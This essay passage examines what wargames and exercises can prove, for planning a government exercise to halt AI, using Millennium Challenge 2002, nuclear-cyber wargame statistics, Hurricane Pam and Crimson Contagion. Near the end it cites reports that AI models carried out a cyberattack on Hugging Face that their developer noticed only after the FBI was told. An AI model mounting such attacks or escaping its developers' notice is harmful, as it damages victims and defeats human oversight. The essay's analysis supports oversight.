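Van Riper complained about Unified Vision, and the command promised him that the next year's exercise would be an honest contest. Millennium Challenge 2002 lasted three weeks, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some at computers and others on live manoeuvres. An American blue team faced a red team, led by Van Riper, that represented a country resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, said beforehand that the red team could win.

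Blue opened with an ultimatum to surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier so that Blue could not intercept them. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

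The organisers refloated most of the sunk ships. In his account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper says that they worked out the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue, then counted only four ships as destroyed. A software fault had helped his attack by stopping some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. But when an expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, Blue lost only one ship fewer.

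The organisers kept intervening. They changed the rules for night-time play until only Blue could start a fight on land. They forbade Red to fire at incoming transport aircraft. When Blue could not gather enough troops to capture four islands, they had the defenders of two surrender. When Blue could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location every day until a raid killed him as scheduled. Van Riper had given up command after six days. Officials still announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. According to Zenko, the command later admitted in its final report that it had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted."

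The organisers had a reason to refloat the ships. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing, were available for only 36 hours, and could not have practised realistically without a fleet. The command was using one event both to test ideas and to train troops, and it then presented the scripted part as a successful test.

A government could easily repeat this mistake with a halt. Suppose a ministry plans to test its shutdown order in the morning and practise lifting the halt in the afternoon. If the order fails, the organisers will want to pretend that it worked so that the afternoon session can go ahead. They can do so without harm if they record the morning as a failure and draw no conclusions about the order from the afternoon. They should also log every time they overrule a player, and choose umpires who don't work for the agency whose plan is being tested.

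### Secrecy

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and heard nothing back. The journalist Nate Jones asked the Pentagon for it in 2013 and received it 11 years later, with parts blacked out. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* contrasts it with the official report, which stayed out of public view for years and called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Until the reports came out, outsiders had to choose between Van Riper's word and the officials' denials, a problem historians still have with Proud Prophet.

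Organisers of a halt exercise could publish the rules, the number of games and the log of interventions while keeping the teams' concealment methods secret. Outside reviewers with security clearance could read the unpublished material.

### What four clean runs can prove

Suppose the designers of a halt run four exercises, and the failure they fear most, a leader who refuses to sign the order, never happens. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the runs leave open at 95% confidence:

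*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a plan gets through four exercises without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is 53%, at 95% confidence. A plan that failed that often would still get through all four about once in 20 attempts.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 115 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies when every run gives the same result. Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times, and in every run the players' response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. The true share of such groups whose response would depend on blame could still be as low as 47%.

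These figures are optimistic, because real runs are not independent. The same facilitators usually present the same script to people from the same few institutions, some of whom may have heard how earlier games went. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising relied on three lead facilitators. As an invented example, suppose that each ran a third of the games and that results under the same facilitator had a modest correlation of 0.2. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.2, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator. The 43 games would then be worth about 12 independent ones, and the highest failure rate they could not rule out would rise from 7% to about 22%.

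Running more games also can't correct an assumption that all the games share. If the president trusts the intelligence agencies in every script, organisers can run 300 games and learn nothing about a president who doesn't. They learn more from a limited budget if they change the facilitators, the players and parts of the script between runs.

### An experiment with 115 teams

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war, and ran enough games to compare one version with another. Many scholars feared that a country whose nuclear command system could be hacked would launch its weapons before it lost control of them.

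The researchers recruited 580 players and formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a fictional country. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength seizes a disputed region. In the second, more serious crisis, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had a way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. Because the briefings were random, a large difference between the groups probably came from the briefing rather than from differences between the players, such as how many were generals.

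No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams with both the cyber weapon and the weakness. No other team did. The weakness mostly made players more cautious, because they doubted that their own missiles would launch. But it also led some teams to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to machines, which could make an accidental war more likely.

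About ten teams (9%) used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. If the cyber weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that all ten would come from that half is about one in 1,000. The main result is therefore unlikely to be luck. The gap between 21% and 11% could easily be luck, since it may amount to only three teams.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, but the evidence for that is more mixed. The briefing gave the cyber weapon a high probability of success, so some of the players' confidence came from the designers. But the briefing about the weakness used nearly the same words, and players tended to downplay it. A little over 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway.

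Random assignment would suit a halt exercise well. In the warehouse game, organisers could draw lots to decide which groups get the agreed ladder of responses, but they would need many players. Suppose teams attack in 30% of games without the ladder and 10% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, the organisers would need about 62 games of each version. With 13 new players in each game, that is about 1,600 people. With a simpler five-player game, it would be about 620.

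### Who plays, and what they can lose

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the players may still be unlike a real cabinet. In the cyber study, 71% of the players were American, 18% were students or at the start of their careers, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. They chose their own roles, so the first person to speak might have become a team's head of state. Schneider and colleagues suggest that later studies examine how expertise and culture change the results. A halt exercise could do this by giving the same crisis to students, military officers and former ministers. If all three groups react to the treaty in the same way, their reaction probably doesn't depend much on professional experience.

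Players also have little to lose, because even players absorbed in the game don't have to face voters or a judge afterwards. In the second crisis, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, although an alert raises the risk of accidental war. The game had no opponent who could react and no umpire who could announce an accident, so the alert had no consequences for the teams. The researchers do argue that three hours of group discussion is more absorbing than a questionnaire, and they cite Schelling's memory of players who came to see a game as something that could be real.

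Organisers can add some of that pressure by telling players at the start that they will have to defend their decisions to a hostile committee the next day. They could also ask for a real commitment. If officials say during the game that the country needs physical shutdown switches in data centres, the organisers could bring them a draft budget request a week later and see how many sign it.

### Insight or data

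Many wargame designers would object that counting results misses the point of a game. Schelling, for example, valued the surprises an opponent springs on a player. Schneider and colleagues had to remove the opponent to make their teams comparable, so no team could surprise another.

One game can expose a loophole in a treaty but cannot show how often governments would use it. Games in which the opponent chooses its own moves are better for finding problems, while games with a fixed script and random assignment are better for measuring them. Because scripted experiments need so many players, organisers should probably start with free play and save the experiment for one or two questions on which the design of the halt depends.

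### Stories that seem likelier than they are

The AI Futures Project also warns that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can make its writers overestimate how likely it is. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. People rate an event as more likely when they find it easy to imagine. Adding more players to an exercise won't solve this problem for written scenarios.

Adding detail to a scenario should lower the estimate of its probability, even if it makes the story more convincing. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh step, also 80% likely, would lower it to about 9%. This applies equally to scenarios in which a halt saves the world and those in which the halt collapses.

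The group's remedies are to write several scenarios with different starting points, ask outsiders to look for gaps, and prefer policies that would also work in other futures. Organisers could measure the effect directly by asking players before and after the exercise how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the average estimate doubles even though nobody has learned anything new about the real world, the story probably caused much of the increase.

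### Exercises as advocacy

Some organisers want the audience to be frightened. Curi's October 2026 Axios report on how AI companies are rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe also mentions that many unnamed industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. Less than five hours later, Tech Times UK published *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026), a headline that attributed the opinion of some insiders to whole companies.

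In *The Day After 2*, a critique of the Axios report, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that the news media treat the scenario as evidence of the threat. Readers see serious people rehearsing for a disaster and assume it must be a serious possibility. Lawson compares such exercises to content marketing, aimed in this case at members of Congress. He also points to a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. The US is now at war with Iran, and he writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

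One bad guess from 30 years ago does not discredit the method, and Lawson agrees that contingency planning is worthwhile. His criticism also applies to people who worry about AI for reasons other than profit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say one of Intelligence Rising's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so a game that alarms its players has partly succeeded, whether or not the alarm is justified.

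A threat may be real whatever the organiser's motive, but evidence for it has to come from outside the exercise. Some comes from Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), which cites reports that OpenAI's models carried out their attack on Hugging Face in hours, when a human hacker would have needed weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. These reports are good evidence that AI systems can carry out serious cyberattacks and that their developers may miss them, but much weaker evidence that such an attack will cut off a country's power or water within a year.

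Readers could judge an exercise more easily if its organisers said what evidence they have for the threat apart from the script, who paid for the exercise, and what the funders want from the government. The organisers should also promise beforehand to publish the results even if the players cope well, because otherwise the public may hear only about the exercises that ended badly.

### Hurricane Pam

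A government can also ignore a sound exercise. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies spent a week planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that floods New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on the disaster, describes what officials did between the exercise and the storm.

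Planners already knew that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants calculated that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. They reported that transport planning was less than 10% complete. No level of government arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck.

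Lack of money was part of the problem. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) thought the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise, choosing it partly because other studies had covered it. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), nobody rescheduled that session until July 2005.

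Pam changed how some people responded to Katrina. Rescue crews adopted its "lily pad" method, leaving survivors on the nearest safe high ground and going back for more, while others were supposed to take the survivors to medical centres. Pam's planners had envisioned three of these centres, and two received people during Katrina. The Senate chapter calls the concept only half successful, but many participants thought even the unfinished plans had been useful.

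Rescue crews and doctors could largely use these ideas on their own authority, but the buses required contracts, qualified drivers and money from several governments before there was any emergency. This may explain why only one of the two findings changed the response.

Pam also shows that a scenario can be useful without being an accurate forecast. It predicted 67,000 deaths, and Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, but it correctly predicted that people without cars would need buses.

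### Pandemics and banks

The US health department, HHS, ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. The draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) warns that the government had too few sources of money for a severe flu pandemic, and that two federal plans did not explain how the government would organise itself when HHS was in charge.

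Covid-19 soon exposed the second problem. According to the Senate homeland security committee's majority report (HSGAC, 2022), HHS led the response through a White House task force from 29 January 2020, the vice president took over on 26 February, and FEMA became the lead agency on 19 March. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

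The federal government had little time to act on the exercise's findings. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the federal response to Covid-19 began. Officials could have settled who was in charge soon after the exercise ended in August 2019, but building up supplies would have taken longer. Organisers of a halt exercise should therefore send urgent findings to the responsible officials within days and finish the full report later.

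Britain had a similar experience with banks. Its Treasury, central bank and financial regulator rehearsed a banking crisis in the years before Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, ran short of money in 2007. The rehearsals exposed gaps in the arrangements for handling a failing bank, but Parliament passed the necessary emergency law only after customers had queued in the streets to withdraw their savings.

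### Who has to be convinced

The 1983 Hollywood film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the US nuclear command system, may have influenced policy more than any of these exercises. The film was no more rigorous than Pam, but President Reagan saw it. Schneider and colleagues write that it inspired him to order a major review of the command system's weaknesses, which led to a national security directive in 1984.

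Millennium Challenge had a similar effect on B. B. Bell, the blue team's commander, who lost his fleet and called the defeat a "eureka" moment. According to Zenko, Bell later set up, by his own estimate, at least 20 red teams to look for weaknesses in the plans of the forces he commanded. He could do this without asking for permission or much money.

Like the buses in the Hurricane Pam exercise, and unlike the lily pads, an off switch would have to be prepared jointly and at considerable cost, by several agencies, AI companies and electricity suppliers, while nothing was visibly wrong. Someone who controls a budget should therefore take part in the exercise, and each finding should have a deadline and a named official responsible for it. The organisers can then repeat the part that failed. For example, if players could not disconnect a data centre's backup generators in March, the same players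 should try again in September.
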